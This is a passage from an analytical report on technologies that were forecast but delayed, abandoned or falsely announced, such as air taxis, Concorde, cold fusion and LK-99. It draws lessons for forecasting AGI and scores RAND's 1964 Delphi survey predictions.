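### Air taxis and road-going models

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded iRobot, has published forecasts with specific dates since 2018 and scores them every January. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, complains that the meaning of "flying car" has changed. In 2018 it meant a vehicle that could both drive on roads and fly. Companies now use it for electric aircraft that take off vertically and carry passengers between fixed landing sites, and most of these aircraft can't drive on roads.

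Even this easier goal has been delayed. In 2022 investors put $352 million into the German company Volocopter, and a report on the deal predicted that air taxis would earn $1.5 billion worldwide in 2025. According to Brooks, they earned nothing from flights that year. Volocopter became insolvent and had to reorganise, while its German rival Lilium, which once had 800 employees, went bankrupt twice.

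The American companies Joby and Archer survived. Joby completed a transition with a pilot aboard in April 2025, and in November it flew between two sites in Dubai. Archer had not shown a piloted transition by the end of that year and had cancelled three planned air show appearances. It promised flights for paying customers in the second half of 2026. China's aviation authority has moved faster than the American one. It certified EHang's pilotless two-seater in 2023, and in March 2025 it licensed two operators to carry paying passengers, initially on sightseeing trips.

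In mid-2026, Brooks wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026) that no electric air taxi was yet in commercial service. That claim is less certain for China than for the United States because EHang holds licences there, but they are for sightseeing, which is still far from a transport network.

Three other companies still include a road vehicle in their designs. Klein Vision, in Slovakia, makes a car with fold-out wings, and the car flew between two Slovak cities in 2021. Alef, in California, is developing a car with rotors under its bodywork, and in 2025 it released film of a prototype hopping over a parked car. Xpeng, in China, has designed a six-wheeled van that carries a separate two-seat aircraft inside, which cannot drive on roads.

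| Vehicle | Hardest test met | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Klein Vision AirCar | Demonstration | Slovak airworthiness certificate, 2022 |
| Alef Model A | Demonstration, by a prototype | Short flights, 2025 |
| Xpeng van and aircraft | Demonstration, as two vehicles | Trial production, late 2025 |
| Joby air taxi | Demonstration | Flight between two sites, November 2025 |
| Archer air taxi | Demonstration, without a piloted transition | Paid flights promised for late 2026 |
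| EHang EH216-S | Demonstration, with a licence for practical use | Chinese operating licences, March 2025 |

None of them meets the test of widespread use. Individuals can also order small aircraft for private use, such as the $190,000 single-seat Pivotal Helix. Brooks reports that a *Wall Street Journal* reporter needed seven days of training and an anti-sickness drug before he could fly one, and could then fly it only over private farmland or water.

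The dated promises Brooks collects are more useful than his score on his own forecasts, which are cautious. In 2018 he wrote that an American with enough money would not be able to buy a true flying car before 2036. He also predicted that flying cars would not reach 0.01% of American cars, or roughly 28,000 vehicles, before 2042, or 0.1% before 2050. "Not before" forecasts are easy to get right if the event never happens, so his success so far is weak evidence of skill. He can also be strict about definitions. He had predicted that no American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of destination before 2032. By January 2025 Waymo offered something very similar in San Francisco, but Brooks did not count it as a clear miss, because remote staff sometimes help the cars.

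These promises were wrong mostly about timing, and an air taxi service is likely to operate somewhere within a few years. Vehicles that both drive and fly have worse prospects, because better batteries and software don't remove the conflict between the design requirements for driving and flying. A reasonable estimate is that there is about a 75% chance they never become ordinary transport.

### How many supersonic airliners the airlines wanted

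In the late 1960s American officials expected airlines to buy about 500 supersonic airliners by 1990. By 1967 airlines had taken options on 74 Concordes, which Britain and France were developing together, and had reserved more than 100 of Boeing's larger and faster design, the 2707. Options committed airlines to very little, so these figures measured interest more than demand.

Congress cancelled the 2707's funding in 1971, before Boeing had finished a prototype. Pan Am and TWA gave up their Concorde options in January 1973, nine months before the oil crisis, and most other airlines did the same. The manufacturers built 20 Concordes, and 14 entered service, seven each with British Airways and Air France. The Soviet Tupolev Tu-144 carried passengers on only 55 flights.

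Concorde did what its designers had promised. It carried about 100 people at twice the speed of sound and crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours, half the usual time. It also burned far more fuel. For any aircraft in level flight,

fuel energy per seat per metre = w / (η × L/D)

where w is the aircraft's weight per seat, η is the share of the fuel's energy that its engines turn into useful work, and L/D is the ratio of lift to drag. Concorde weighed about twice as much per seat as a Boeing 747. Its lift was about 7 times its drag at cruising speed, compared with about 17 times for the 747, because making shock waves takes energy. Its engines were about 20% more efficient at that speed, which recovered some of the loss. Concorde therefore used about 2 × (17/7) / 1.2, or four times, as much fuel per seat.

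In 1997 a return Concorde ticket between New York and London cost $7,995, more than 30 times the cheapest fare on the route. Switching from the cheapest fare cost about $1,000 for each hour saved. Enough people paid this for British Airways to cover Concorde's running costs in many years, but the British and French governments had already absorbed the development costs. A crash near Paris killed 113 people in July 2000, and demand for air travel slumped after the attacks of September 2001. British Airways and Air France retired Concorde in 2003 as maintenance costs rose. It never had a successor (BNN Bloomberg, *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde*, 2026).

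### Sonic booms and the American ban

An aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves along its length. On the way to the ground these merge into two sudden pressure changes, one from the nose and one from the tail, which people below hear as a boom. In 1964 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had military aircraft make 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City in six months to see how residents would react. By the end, about a quarter of those interviewed said they could never learn to live with the booms. BNN Bloomberg calls the test a major catalyst for the end of commercial supersonic flight over the United States.

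In 1973 the FAA banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States without special permission. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) explains that the ban was meant to prevent sonic booms. The agency restricted speed itself because researchers at the time could not identify an acceptable level of boom, and nobody could reliably monitor or control booms.

There are now two ways around the problem. One relies on sound travelling faster in warm air. Sound travels at about 295 metres per second at cruising height, where the air is about −56°C, and at about 340 near the ground. If an aircraft flies at a speed between the two, its shock waves bend upwards as they enter the warmer air and never reach the ground. The American company Boom Supersonic demonstrated this technique, called Mach cutoff, on 10 February 2025 with the XB-1, a single-seat test aircraft.

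Publicity for supersonic travel tends to leave out how much Mach cutoff limits speed. In still air the aircraft can't go faster than about 340/295, or 1.15, times the speed of sound at its own height. Ordinary airliners already fly at about 0.85, so the technique makes the cruise about 35% faster and cuts cruising time by about a quarter, whereas Concorde halved the journey time.

The other approach changes the aircraft's shape so that the shock waves don't merge into a loud boom. NASA is testing it with the X-59, a long-nosed aircraft that first flew on 28 October 2025. It first flew faster than sound in June 2026, reaching Mach 1.1, or 1.1 times the speed of sound (Ryan, 2026, *NASA X-59 Makes First Supersonic Flight*). On 12 June it reached its mission conditions of Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet (Aviation Week, 2026, *NASA X-59 Flies At Mach 1.4 ‘Mission Conditions’*). By October it had reached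 Mach 1.53 (cockpit display published by NASA, 2026), and by the end of that month it had flown more than 40 times (AIN, 2026, *X-59 Heads to Florida as NASA Marks One-year First-flight Anniversary*). NASA still has to measure the noise on the ground and then find out whether people below will tolerate it.

### What regulators have done since 2025

In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban. The agency published a proposal on 2 July 2026 and gave the public until 17 August to comment, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens (2026). The proposal would let operators exceed the speed of sound over land if the boom never raised the pressure on the ground by more than 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom raised it by about 2 pounds per square foot, or about 18 times the limit. Operators would have to show the FAA that they could stay within the limit, but would not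 need permission for each flight.

The presidential order requires a final rule by 6 June 2027, but that rule alone would not put a supersonic airliner into service. The FAA has yet to set limits for noise at take-off and landing, and it doesn't expect manufacturers to apply for certification until it does. The proposed limit of 0.11 pounds per square foot suits Mach cutoff, but it would still forbid a softened boom like the X-59's if the boom exceeded that level. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, does not expect to finish its own standard for such booms until 2031.

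Boom Supersonic's planned airliner, Overture, is a deferred technology. The company once said Overture would carry passengers in 2023, but by 2025 it was aiming for about the end of the decade. Repealing the ban on supersonic flight over land would open more routes to Overture, but it would not change the weight, drag and fuel use that made Concorde expensive.

### Which cause mattered most

Cost, regulation, noise, weak demand and cheaper substitutes all played some part, but Concorde's high running costs and competition from the 747 mattered most. The 747, which entered service in 1970, offered the same journey for much less, and most passengers preferred to save money. Regulation and noise cannot explain why airlines bought so few Concordes even for ocean routes, because the American ban never applied over the Atlantic, where Concorde flew for decades. Development costs can't explain it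 either, because taxpayers had paid them.

The ban probably worsened the already poor economics of supersonic airliners. It shrank the market by closing routes such as New York to Los Angeles, and a larger market might have paid for a cheaper second generation of aircraft.

Regulation explains even less of the Aerocar's failure, since Taylor got it certified but couldn't find 500 buyers. An ordinary car and an ordinary aircraft did its two jobs better. Noise and landing sites matter more for air taxis, which have to operate in cities, but air taxi companies also compete with cars that cost far less to run.

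### Economic abandonment and AGI

Weak demand is the least likely of these causes to stop AGI. Concorde saved passengers a few hours, whereas AGI would do work that now earns a large share of the world's wages. Employers would want it if it were reliable and cost less than human workers. Running costs could still keep an early version out of most workplaces, as they kept Concorde off most routes.

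A cheaper substitute is more plausible. Companies might find that specialised programs can do most of the profitable work, just as a separate car and aircraft worked better than the Aerocar. They would then have less reason to pay for a single system that can do everything. The comparison is imperfect, because adding wings makes a car worse, while combining abilities in one program need not make each of them worse.

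Public opposition could also lead to a ban on AGI. The residents of Oklahoma City heard the booms but got no faster journeys, and people who lose work to AI might also feel that they bear the harm without the benefit. The American ban on supersonic flight has lasted 53 years, so a rule adopted because officials cannot define a safe level may last a long time. But Britain and France went on with Concorde after Congress stopped the 2707, and a ban on AGI would likewise have to cover every country able to build it to prevent its development.

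If companies built AGI and then abandoned it as too expensive, it would still have arrived by the demonstration test, as Concorde and the Aerocar did. The 2707 is the closer parallel for forecasting whether AGI will ever exist, because its backers stopped paying before anyone had flown one. Investors could likewise lose patience with AI while AGI still needed several more years of expensive research.

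Software is much less likely than aircraft to be abandoned once it works. Each additional Concorde required another airframe and four more engines, and every crossing burned tens of tonnes of fuel. A developer can copy a working program for almost nothing and run it on computers that already exist for other purposes. Running each copy may still be expensive because it uses chips and electricity, but low copying costs mean that a few profitable uses could keep AGI in service, whereas Concorde needed airports, spare parts and trained crews for a fleet of 14. Low copying costs don't prevent AGI from being abandoned during development, because somebody has to pay the full cost of developing the first working program.

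## Cold fusion, LK-99 and other announced breakthroughs that failed

The Aerocar and Concorde worked, although few people used them. Some other technologies failed at an earlier stage, when scientists announced a remarkable result and other laboratories found that the claim was wrong. Repeating an experiment provides evidence about the announced result, but much weaker evidence about whether anybody can reach the same goal by another method.

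### Heat from a jar of heavy water

On 23 March 1989 the University of Utah announced that the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature. Their cell was a jar of heavy water, which contains deuterium in place of ordinary hydrogen, with a palladium electrode and a platinum one. An electric current split the water and drove deuterium into the palladium, a metal that absorbs large amounts of it. Pons and Fleischmann measured more heat than the current could have produced, and concluded that deuterium nuclei were fusing inside the metal. Their April paper reported excess heat of 5% to 111% of the power supplied.

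Within hours, laboratories around the world were trying to repeat the cold fusion experiment. The US government ordered a review, and the Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989) estimates that Americans spent several tens of millions of dollars on these attempts.

Physicists had good reason to doubt that palladium would help. Two deuterium nuclei must come within about 0.00001 nanometres of each other to fuse. In palladium they are at least 0.17 nanometres apart, more than twice as far as in a molecule of deuterium gas. Quantum mechanics lets nuclei cross such a gap very occasionally, but according to the review's calculation, even a mass of deuterium gas equal to the Sun's would produce only one fusion a year.

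Fusion would also have left obvious traces. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they produce helium-3 and a neutron about half the time, and tritium and a proton the rest of the time. On average this releases 3.65 million electronvolts, so one watt of heat requires about 1.7 trillion fusions a second. Those would release roughly 850 billion neutrons a second, enough to kill anyone who stood beside the jar for a few hours. Pons and Fleischmann reported about a billion times fewer neutrons than fusion would have released in producing the heat they claimed.

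Pons and Fleischmann were wrong even about those neutrons. Their published evidence was a peak in their gamma-ray readings, since water gives off gamma rays when it captures neutrons. Physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) pointed out that the peak was narrower than that type of detector could produce, and the review concluded that the peak came from a fault in the apparatus. Other Utah scientists later monitored Pons's laboratory for 67 hours while several cells were running and found no neutrons above the natural background.

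### How a cell can appear to make heat

The claim of excess heat was harder to test. Splitting heavy water takes energy, and in an open cell that energy leaves with the deuterium and oxygen that bubble away. Experimenters therefore calculated

excess heat = Q + 1.527 I − V I

Here Q is the heat they measured, V is the voltage and I is the current, so V I is the electrical power supplied and 1.527 I is the power that leaves with the gas. The formula holds only if none of the gas turns back into water inside the cell. For example, a cell running at 5 volts and 1 amp takes in 5 watts, and the experimenter expects about 3.5 watts of heat. If a third of the gas recombines unnoticed, it releases about 0.5 watts of additional heat, and the cell appears to produce excess heat equal to 10% of its input.

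Most of the reported heat excesses were smaller than 1.527 I watts, where I is the cell current in amps, so they could in principle have come from deuterium and oxygen recombining inside the cell. In Pons and Fleischmann's paper, only two of nine cells exceeded that amount, and only slightly. Closed cells avoid the problem by recombining all the gas and capturing the heat, and most experimenters who used them found no excess. The usual calibration method also tended to overestimate heat, and a calibration error of a few per cent would have invalidated nearly all the positive reports.

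### Counting the replications

The Energy Research Advisory Board listed 18 groups with published or forthcoming results. Five, including Pons and Fleischmann's, had found excess heat, and 13 had not. Among groups with unpublished reports, 11 had seen excess heat or bursts of it in some cells, and 13 had seen none.

The positive results were not independent of one another, so a simple count of 16 against 26 overstates the evidence for cold fusion. Nearly all the published positive results came from open cells, which are vulnerable to the same error. When groups that had found excess heat sent their cells or materials to other laboratories, those laboratories usually failed to confirm it. Members of the review panel visited six research sites and never saw a cell that its owners said was producing excess heat at the time. One group at Texas A&M University announced a confirmation in April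 and retracted it by June.

Some of the searches that found no fusion were thorough. A group at the California Institute of Technology tried different electrolytes and several ways of preparing the palladium, and its paper, *Searches for low-temperature nuclear fusion of deuterium in palladium*, reports no excess heat, neutrons, gamma rays, tritium or helium. Sandia National Laboratories told the Energy Research Advisory Board in June 1989 that it had run Utah-type cells for up to 45 days with no sign of fusion. It had recorded bursts of neutrons in another type of cell but identified them as false positives.

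The panel had drafted its verdict by July, less than four months after the announcement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Advisers Urge Halting Federal ‘Cold Fusion’ Research*. In its final report in November, the panel found no convincing evidence that a nuclear process had produced the heat, and advised against special funding. It did not claim to have disproved every report of cold fusion. Nobody could explain the occasional bursts of heat, and supporters could always say that a failed experiment had lacked some unknown condition.

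### Cold fusion after 1989

The US Department of Energy reviewed cold fusion again after a group of scientists asked it to (*Report of the Review of Low Energy Nuclear Reactions*, 2004). Most of the reviewers found the evidence inconclusive, while one considered it conclusive, according to Greco's *Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports* (2021). Experimenters had detected helium-4 in 5 of 16 cases of apparent excess heat, but at levels so close to the background that contamination could explain them. Contamination had already misled two German chemists in the 1920s, who believed that palladium had turned hydrogen into helium until they realised that the helium came from the air.

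In 2015 Google began funding a more careful search for cold fusion by several North American institutions, at a cost of about $10 million. *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (2019), published in *Nature*, reports that the researchers found no evidence of it. According to Discover's *What Is Cold Fusion?*, they still thought it too early to rule cold fusion out entirely, partly because it is difficult to keep palladium packed with enough deuterium for a reliable measurement.

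Curtis Berlinguette, a chemist on that project, published a positive result in *Nature* in August 2025, but it came from a fusion method that physicists have known since 1934 rather than from cold fusion. His team fired deuterium ions at a palladium target and counted the neutrons. An electrochemical cell then loaded more deuterium into the palladium from the other side. One volt packed in as much deuterium as 800 atmospheres of pressure normally would. The University of British Columbia's *Researchers use electrochemistry to boost nuclear fusion rates* (2025) reports that the added deuterium raised the fusion rate by an average of 15%.

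The experiment shows that electrochemistry can give the incoming ions more nuclei to hit. It doesn't support Pons and Fleischmann, who used no ion beam and based their claim on heat, which Berlinguette's team did not measure. It is also far from a source of power. Physics World's *Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target* (2025) puts the experiment's energy output at less than a ten-billionth of its input.

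*Enhanced nuclear fusion in the sub-keV energy regime* (Karahadian, Colborne et al., July 2026) reported a more direct test. The researchers loaded palladium and titanium foils electrochemically and detected no fusion above the background when the ion beam was off. With the beam on, the fusion yield stopped falling as they slowed the ions below about 2,000 electronvolts, although standard theory predicts a steep decline. At the lowest energies, the yield was more than 10¹⁸ times the prediction for bare nuclei. They suggest several possible causes, including defects in the metal, but have not identified one. Even their slowest ions had thousands of times the energy of an atom at room temperature, and the fusion rates are far too low to generate power.

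### LK-99

A superconductor carries electricity with no resistance. Known superconductors work only when very cold, under enormous pressure, or both. In July 2023 a group in South Korea posted papers online announcing a superconductor that worked at ordinary pressure and at temperatures up to about 127°C. The material, LK-99, contained lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen. Its resistance dropped sharply at about 104°C, and a video showed a piece of it partly floating above a magnet.

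The recipe for LK-99 also produced copper sulfide as an impurity. The chemist Prashant Jain pointed out that copper sulfide's crystal structure and resistance both change sharply at 104°C, as *The characteristics of LK-99 by Cu2S removal using ammonia solution* (2023) recounts. Zhu and colleagues, in *First order transition in Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O (0.9<x<1.1) containing Cu2S* (2023), then measured pure copper sulfide and LK-99 containing it. They reproduced the sudden drop in resistance, but the resistance never reached zero. *Synthesis and characterisation of LK-99* (2023) puts the drop at between a thousandfold and ten-thousandfold, which can look like superconductivity on a graph.

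*Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99* (2023) describes the most complete test. The researchers followed the Korean recipe closely and saw the same electrical and magnetic effects. A sample they made without copper sulfide showed none of these effects and was an excellent insulator, while pure copper sulfide did show them. This is better evidence than a failed replication alone, because it explains what the Korean group had seen. The partial floating proved little, since ordinary magnetic materials can do that too.

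Most specialists had concluded by mid-August, about four weeks after the first papers, that LK-99 was not a superconductor. No replication attempt had found superconductivity by then. Labs could test the claim quickly because the ingredients were cheap, the recipe was public, and everyone agreed on what a superconductor should do.

### The Dias retractions and the search in 2026

Ranga Dias, a physicist at the University of Rochester, made two similar claims in *Nature*. In 2020 his team reported that a compound of carbon, sulfur and hydrogen became a superconductor at 15°C, under about 2.6 million atmospheres. *Nature* retracted the paper in 2022, against the authors' wishes, because the team had processed its magnetic data in a non-standard way that the paper did not describe. In March 2023 the team reported superconductivity at 21°C and only about 10,000 atmospheres, in a compound of lutetium,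 hydrogen and nitrogen. Researchers in Nanjing made a similar compound and saw the same kind of colour change under pressure, but saw no superconductivity. *Nature* retracted the second paper in November 2023, at the request of eight of the paper's eleven authors.

*Physical Review Letters* had retracted another of Dias's papers that summer. An investigation for the University of Rochester concluded in 2024 that he had committed research misconduct. He denied it and later left the university.

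Misconduct can also affect replications. After the engineer Rusi Taleyarkhan reported fusion in collapsing bubbles in 2002, a Purdue University investigation found that he had falsified the independent verification of his work.

Other groups have meanwhile come closer to room-temperature superconductivity. Physicists reported superconductivity at −70°C in sulfur hydride in 2015 and at −30°C in an yttrium compound in 2021, both at more than a million atmospheres. In October 2025 a Chinese team reported it at 25°C in a compound of lanthanum, scandium and hydrogen, at about the pressure Dias had claimed in 2020. If other laboratories confirm that result, room-temperature superconductivity will have passed the demonstration test, but a speck of material squeezed between two diamonds can't be used for wiring. At ordinary pressure, superconductors still work only below −100°C.

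### ZETA

A major laboratory can make the same kind of mistake honestly. By 1958 John Cockcroft, who had split lithium nuclei with Ernest Walton, was director of Harwell, Britain's atomic research laboratory. On 25 January he told 400 reporters that ZETA, a ring-shaped machine, had heated hydrogen gas to five million degrees and produced neutrons (ITER, *Back to the future*). Under questioning, he said he was 90% certain that the neutrons came from fusion. The next day's headline in the *Daily Sketch* was "A Sun of our own!" (ITER, *Sixty years ago*). Three days after the announcement, a member of parliament asked about peaceful uses of the "successful experiment" (Hansard, 1958).

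The neutrons came from fusion caused by instabilities in the gas, not by its heat. The instabilities had created strong electric fields, which accelerated a small number of nuclei along the tube and into slower ones. Basil Rose, a physicist at Harwell, tested this by measuring the neutrons' energies. In a hot gas the nuclei move in every direction, so neutrons leaving in opposite directions should have the same average energy. In ZETA, neutrons travelling one way along the tube had more energy than those travelling the other way. Harwell withdrew its claim in May.

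The distinction mattered because firing a few fast nuclei into colder material wastes most of their energy, as in Cockcroft's lithium experiment. R. S. Pease, a former director of the laboratory, writes in his foreword to Hendry and Lawson's *Fusion Research in the UK 1945-1960* (1993) that excitement overrode the leaders' judgement.

Later in 1958, a machine called Scylla at Los Alamos, New Mexico, did achieve thermonuclear fusion, producing neutrons from a gas that was hot enough to fuse.

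### Claims that AGI already exists

Recent claims that AGI has arrived are harder to test than LK-99 was, because a laboratory could measure LK-99's resistance, but there is no agreed measurement for general intelligence. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus to Chen and colleagues, argues that such claims confuse high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world. Rerunning the benchmarks would not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what the scores mean. Under an October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, an expert panel must verify any declaration by OpenAI that it has reached AGI. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* points out that the panel would first have to decide what counts as AGI.

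### How far a false alarm should change a forecast

Forecasters can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much an announcement, and then its failure, should change their minds. All the numbers in this example are assumed. A laboratory is about to test a new material that has a 10% chance of being a room-temperature superconductor. If the material works, a test comes out positive 80% of the time. If it doesn't, a test comes out positive 10% of the time (the false-alarm rate).

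Suppose a laboratory announces a breakthrough after a material tests positive. Out of 1,000 such materials, 100 would work, and 80 of those would test positive. Of the 900 that would not work, 90 would also test positive. The chance that the announcement is true is 80 out of 170, or 47%.

Two other laboratories then repeat the test independently and find nothing. This would happen to 4% of working materials (0.2 × 0.2) and 81% of useless ones (0.9 × 0.9). That would leave 3.2 of the 80 true announcements and 72.9 of the 90 false ones. The chance that the material works falls to 3.2 out of 76.1, or about 4%.

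The chance that somebody eventually makes a room-temperature superconductor is a different number:

P(goal) = m + (1 − m) × r

Here m is the chance that this material works, and r is the chance that people will succeed some other way if it doesn't. With r at 40%, the probabilities are:

| Stage | This material works | Somebody reaches the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 10% | 46% |
| After the announcement | 47% | 68% |
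| After two failed replications | 4% | 43% |

The failed replications leave almost no case for the material, but the goal is only three percentage points less likely than it was before anyone tested the material. The disappointment feels larger because the announcement had raised the goal's estimated probability to 68%.

The result depends on r. Cold fusion is defined by its method, so it has few alternative routes. If r is 1%, the chance of reaching the goal falls from 11% before the test to 5% after the two failures. A false alarm about cold fusion is therefore fairly strong evidence against cold fusion itself, but hardly any evidence against fusion in tokamaks.

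How strongly a test result counts as evidence also depends on how reliably a real effect appears. Supporters of cold fusion said it worked only occasionally. Suppose a genuine cell gave a positive result in just 10% of tests, the same as the false-alarm rate. Then neither the original success nor the failed replications would be evidence about whether the effect was real.

A false claim to have built AGI would likewise count heavily against the claimed system but only slightly against AGI, as long as developers had other promising approaches. Repeated failures would matter more if each one eliminated an approach, because r would shrink. Failed announcements also need careful counting in any base rate, since LK-99 and Dias's two compounds are three false alarms about the same missing technology, a practical room-temperature superconductor, which is a censored case.

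## How many technologies forecast in the 1960s exist today

We can estimate how often expected technologies fail to arrive by checking lists of forecasts written in advance. Famous cases such as cold fusion and Newcomb's essay on flying machines can't show this, because people picked them after learning the outcome. Two lists from the 1960s are especially well known. RAND, a research organisation in California that advised the US Air Force, produced one from a 1964 expert survey. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published the other, a set of 100 innovations, in 1967.

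### The 1964 survey

For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) asked experts what would happen over the next fifty years. They used the Delphi method, which RAND had developed to collect expert opinion without holding a meeting. *The Delphi Method* (Gordon, 2016) explains that in a meeting the loudest person may prevail over someone with a better argument, and people hesitate to abandon an opinion they have stated in front of colleagues. In a Delphi survey, experts answer a series of questionnaires anonymously. After each round, the organisers send everyone a summary of the answers, with reasons for the unusual ones, and the experts may change their answers.

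Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Forty-two of them were RAND staff or consultants, and the others included Arthur C. Clarke and Isaac Asimov. The experts formed six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart.

In the first questionnaire, Gordon and Helmer asked the science panel for breakthroughs that were urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. They condensed the replies into 49 items, dropped many of those on which the panel disagreed, added a few late suggestions and finished with 31. Because they asked only for feasible ideas, the list probably has a lower failure rate than the full set of ideas scientists were speculating about in 1964.

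### How the answers became a date

In the second questionnaire, each expert divided 100% probability among several future periods for every item. Gordon and Helmer then calculated the year by which that expert's total reached 50%. For example, if an expert gave an item a 20% chance of arriving before 1980, 20% in the 1980s, 20% in the 1990s, and 40% later or never, the total would reach 40% at the end of 1989 and 50% halfway through the 1990s, or about 1995. Later questionnaires asked for the 50% year directly.

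The panel's date was the median of these years. If five experts answered 1970, 1980, 1990, 2020 and never, the panel's date would be 1990. Gordon and Helmer also reported quartiles, the dates that cut off the earliest and latest quarters of the answers. They plotted the results on a time scale that compressed the centuries after 2020 and ended in "never".

Although the scale included "never", a median date is little guide to how likely the experts thought it was that a technology would never arrive. An expert who gave an item a 60% chance of arriving by 1990 and a 40% chance of never arriving would still have a 50% year before 1990. If every panel member held that view, the chart would show a cluster of dates and no "never" answers.

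Opinions moved closer together over the rounds. For a typical repeated question, the gap between the quartiles shrank to five-eighths of its original width. The panel's date for widespread use of personality-changing drugs moved from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983. But Gordon and Helmer reworded that question between rounds, and the panel's membership kept changing. Almost half of the people who served on the science panel answered only one of its four questionnaires. Some of the agreement may therefore come from clearer questions or different people, not from experts persuading one another. Ten years later, *Delphi Assessment*, by another RAND researcher (Sackman, 1974), called the conventional method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

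### The science panel's 31 items

The table sorts the items by their state in December 2026. An item has arrived if it meets its description, and has partly arrived if a substantial part of what was described exists. If the description includes a number, such as 20% of the world's food, an item that falls well short of it counts as absent. The judgments and the totals below are this report's own.

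Gordon and Helmer gave some median dates as numbers and only plotted the others. Their chart lists the items in order of date, so where the table shows a range, the median lay between those of the neighbouring items.

| Item | Median date | State in December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Economically useful desalination | By 1970 | Arrived | Supplies much of the Gulf states' drinking water |
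| 2. Simple, cheap fertility control | 1970 | Arrived | The contraceptive pill is in use worldwide |
| 3. Ultra-light synthetic building materials | 1971 | Arrived | Carbon-fibre composites form about half a Boeing 787's weight |
| 4. Automated language translators | 1971–75 | Arrived | Ordinary phones translate text and speech |
| 5. New organs by transplant or prosthesis | 1971–75 | Arrived | Surgeons transplant over 100,000 organs a year |
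| 6. Reliable weather forecasts | 1975 | Arrived | Reliable for several days ahead |
| 7. Central data store with wide access | 1975–83 | Arrived | Online databases, though not in one building |
| 8. Physical theory reformed and simplified | 1975–83 | Partly arrived | Particle theory is simpler, but no accepted theory unites gravity with quantum mechanics |
| 9. Implanted plastic and electronic organs | 1975–83 | Arrived | Cochlear implants, pacemakers and, usually as a stopgap, artificial hearts |
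| 10. Widely accepted personality-changing drugs | 1983 | Partly arrived | Antidepressants are common, but as treatment for illness |
| 11. X-ray and gamma-ray lasers | 1983–86 | Partly arrived | X-ray lasers exist, gamma-ray lasers do not |
| 12. Controlled fusion power | 1986 | Absent, physically allowed | No power station |
| 13. Primitive artificial life, at least self-copying molecules | 1986–90 | Arrived | Chemists have made molecules that copy themselves |
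| 14. Economically useful seabed mining, excluding oil | 1986–90 | Partly arrived | Diamonds and tin from shallow water, but no commercial deep-sea mine |
| 15. Affordable control of regional weather | 1990 | Absent, physically allowed | Cloud seeding has small, local effects |
| 16. Commercial synthetic protein for food | 1990–94 | Partly arrived | Microbes make it, but purely chemical production costs too much |
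| 17. Tenfold rise in the share of psychotic cases that respond to treatment | 1990–94 | Absent, physically allowed | Treatment improved, but not tenfold |
| 18. General immunization against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | Absent, physically allowed | Each vaccine covers one disease or a few |
| 19. Correction of some hereditary defects by changing genes | 2000 | Arrived | Casgevy, a gene-editing treatment for sickle-cell disease |
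| 20. Ocean farms producing 20% of the world's food | 2000 | Absent, physically allowed | Their share is far smaller |
| 21. Chemicals that make new organs and limbs grow | 2000–20 | Absent, physically allowed | No such treatment for people |
| 22. Drugs that lastingly raise intelligence | 2000–20 | Absent, physically allowed | None known |
| 23. Intelligence extended by linking brain and computer | 2020 | Partly arrived | Implants let paralysed people use computers but do not make anyone cleverer |
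| 24. Ageing slowed enough to add 50 years of life | 2020–2100 | Absent, physically allowed | No such treatment |
| 25. Intelligent animals bred for simple labour | 2020–2100 | Absent, physically allowed | Nobody is seriously trying |
| 26. Two-way communication with extraterrestrials | 2020–2100 | Absent, physically allowed | No confirmed signal |
| 27. Commercial manufacture of many elements from subatomic parts | 2020–2100 | Absent, physically allowed | Far too expensive |
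| 28. Control of gravity | 2020–2100 | Barred by known physics | No known matter can screen or reverse gravity |
| 29. Education by recording information on the brain | 2600 | Absent, physically allowed | Nobody can do this to a person |
| 30. Long coma as a form of time travel | 2600 or later, or never | Absent, physically allowed | Nobody can suspend and revive a person for years |
| 31. Telepathy in communications | 2600 or later, or never | Barred by known physics | Thoughts have no known carrier outside the body |

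Ten of the 31 items have arrived, six have partly arrived, 13 don't exist though physics allows them, and physics appears to rule out the other two. This means 32% of the items exist if only full arrivals count, and 52% if partial ones count too.

Several of these judgments are debatable. The pill was already on sale in the United States when the panel met, so only the "simple and inexpensive" part was still to come. Surgeons had already transplanted kidneys. The tenfold rise in item 17 was arithmetically impossible if more than one psychotic patient in ten already responded to treatment in 1964. Item 8 is a change in scientific theory, not a technology.

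Gordon's own later review lists 13 of the 31 items as on target, including all ten counted as arrived above. The other three are X-ray lasers, psychotropic drugs and synthetic proteins, which he describes more briefly than the survey did, making the forecasts easier to fulfil. "X-ray lasers" leaves out the gamma rays, and "psychotropic drugs" leaves out the social acceptance of changing one's personality. Shortening the descriptions can therefore raise the success rate noticeably, since these three items add about ten percentage points.

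The panel's median forecast for control of gravity was a date before 2100, so at least half of the people who answered expected it eventually, while at least a quarter answered "never". Gordon and Helmer were surprised that the panel had not rejected the idea outright. In *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a short retrospective for RAND, Bauman (2020) wrongly attributes the forecast to a single panelist. The idea of lifting enemy troops off the ground came from Gordon and Helmer, when they speculated about military uses.

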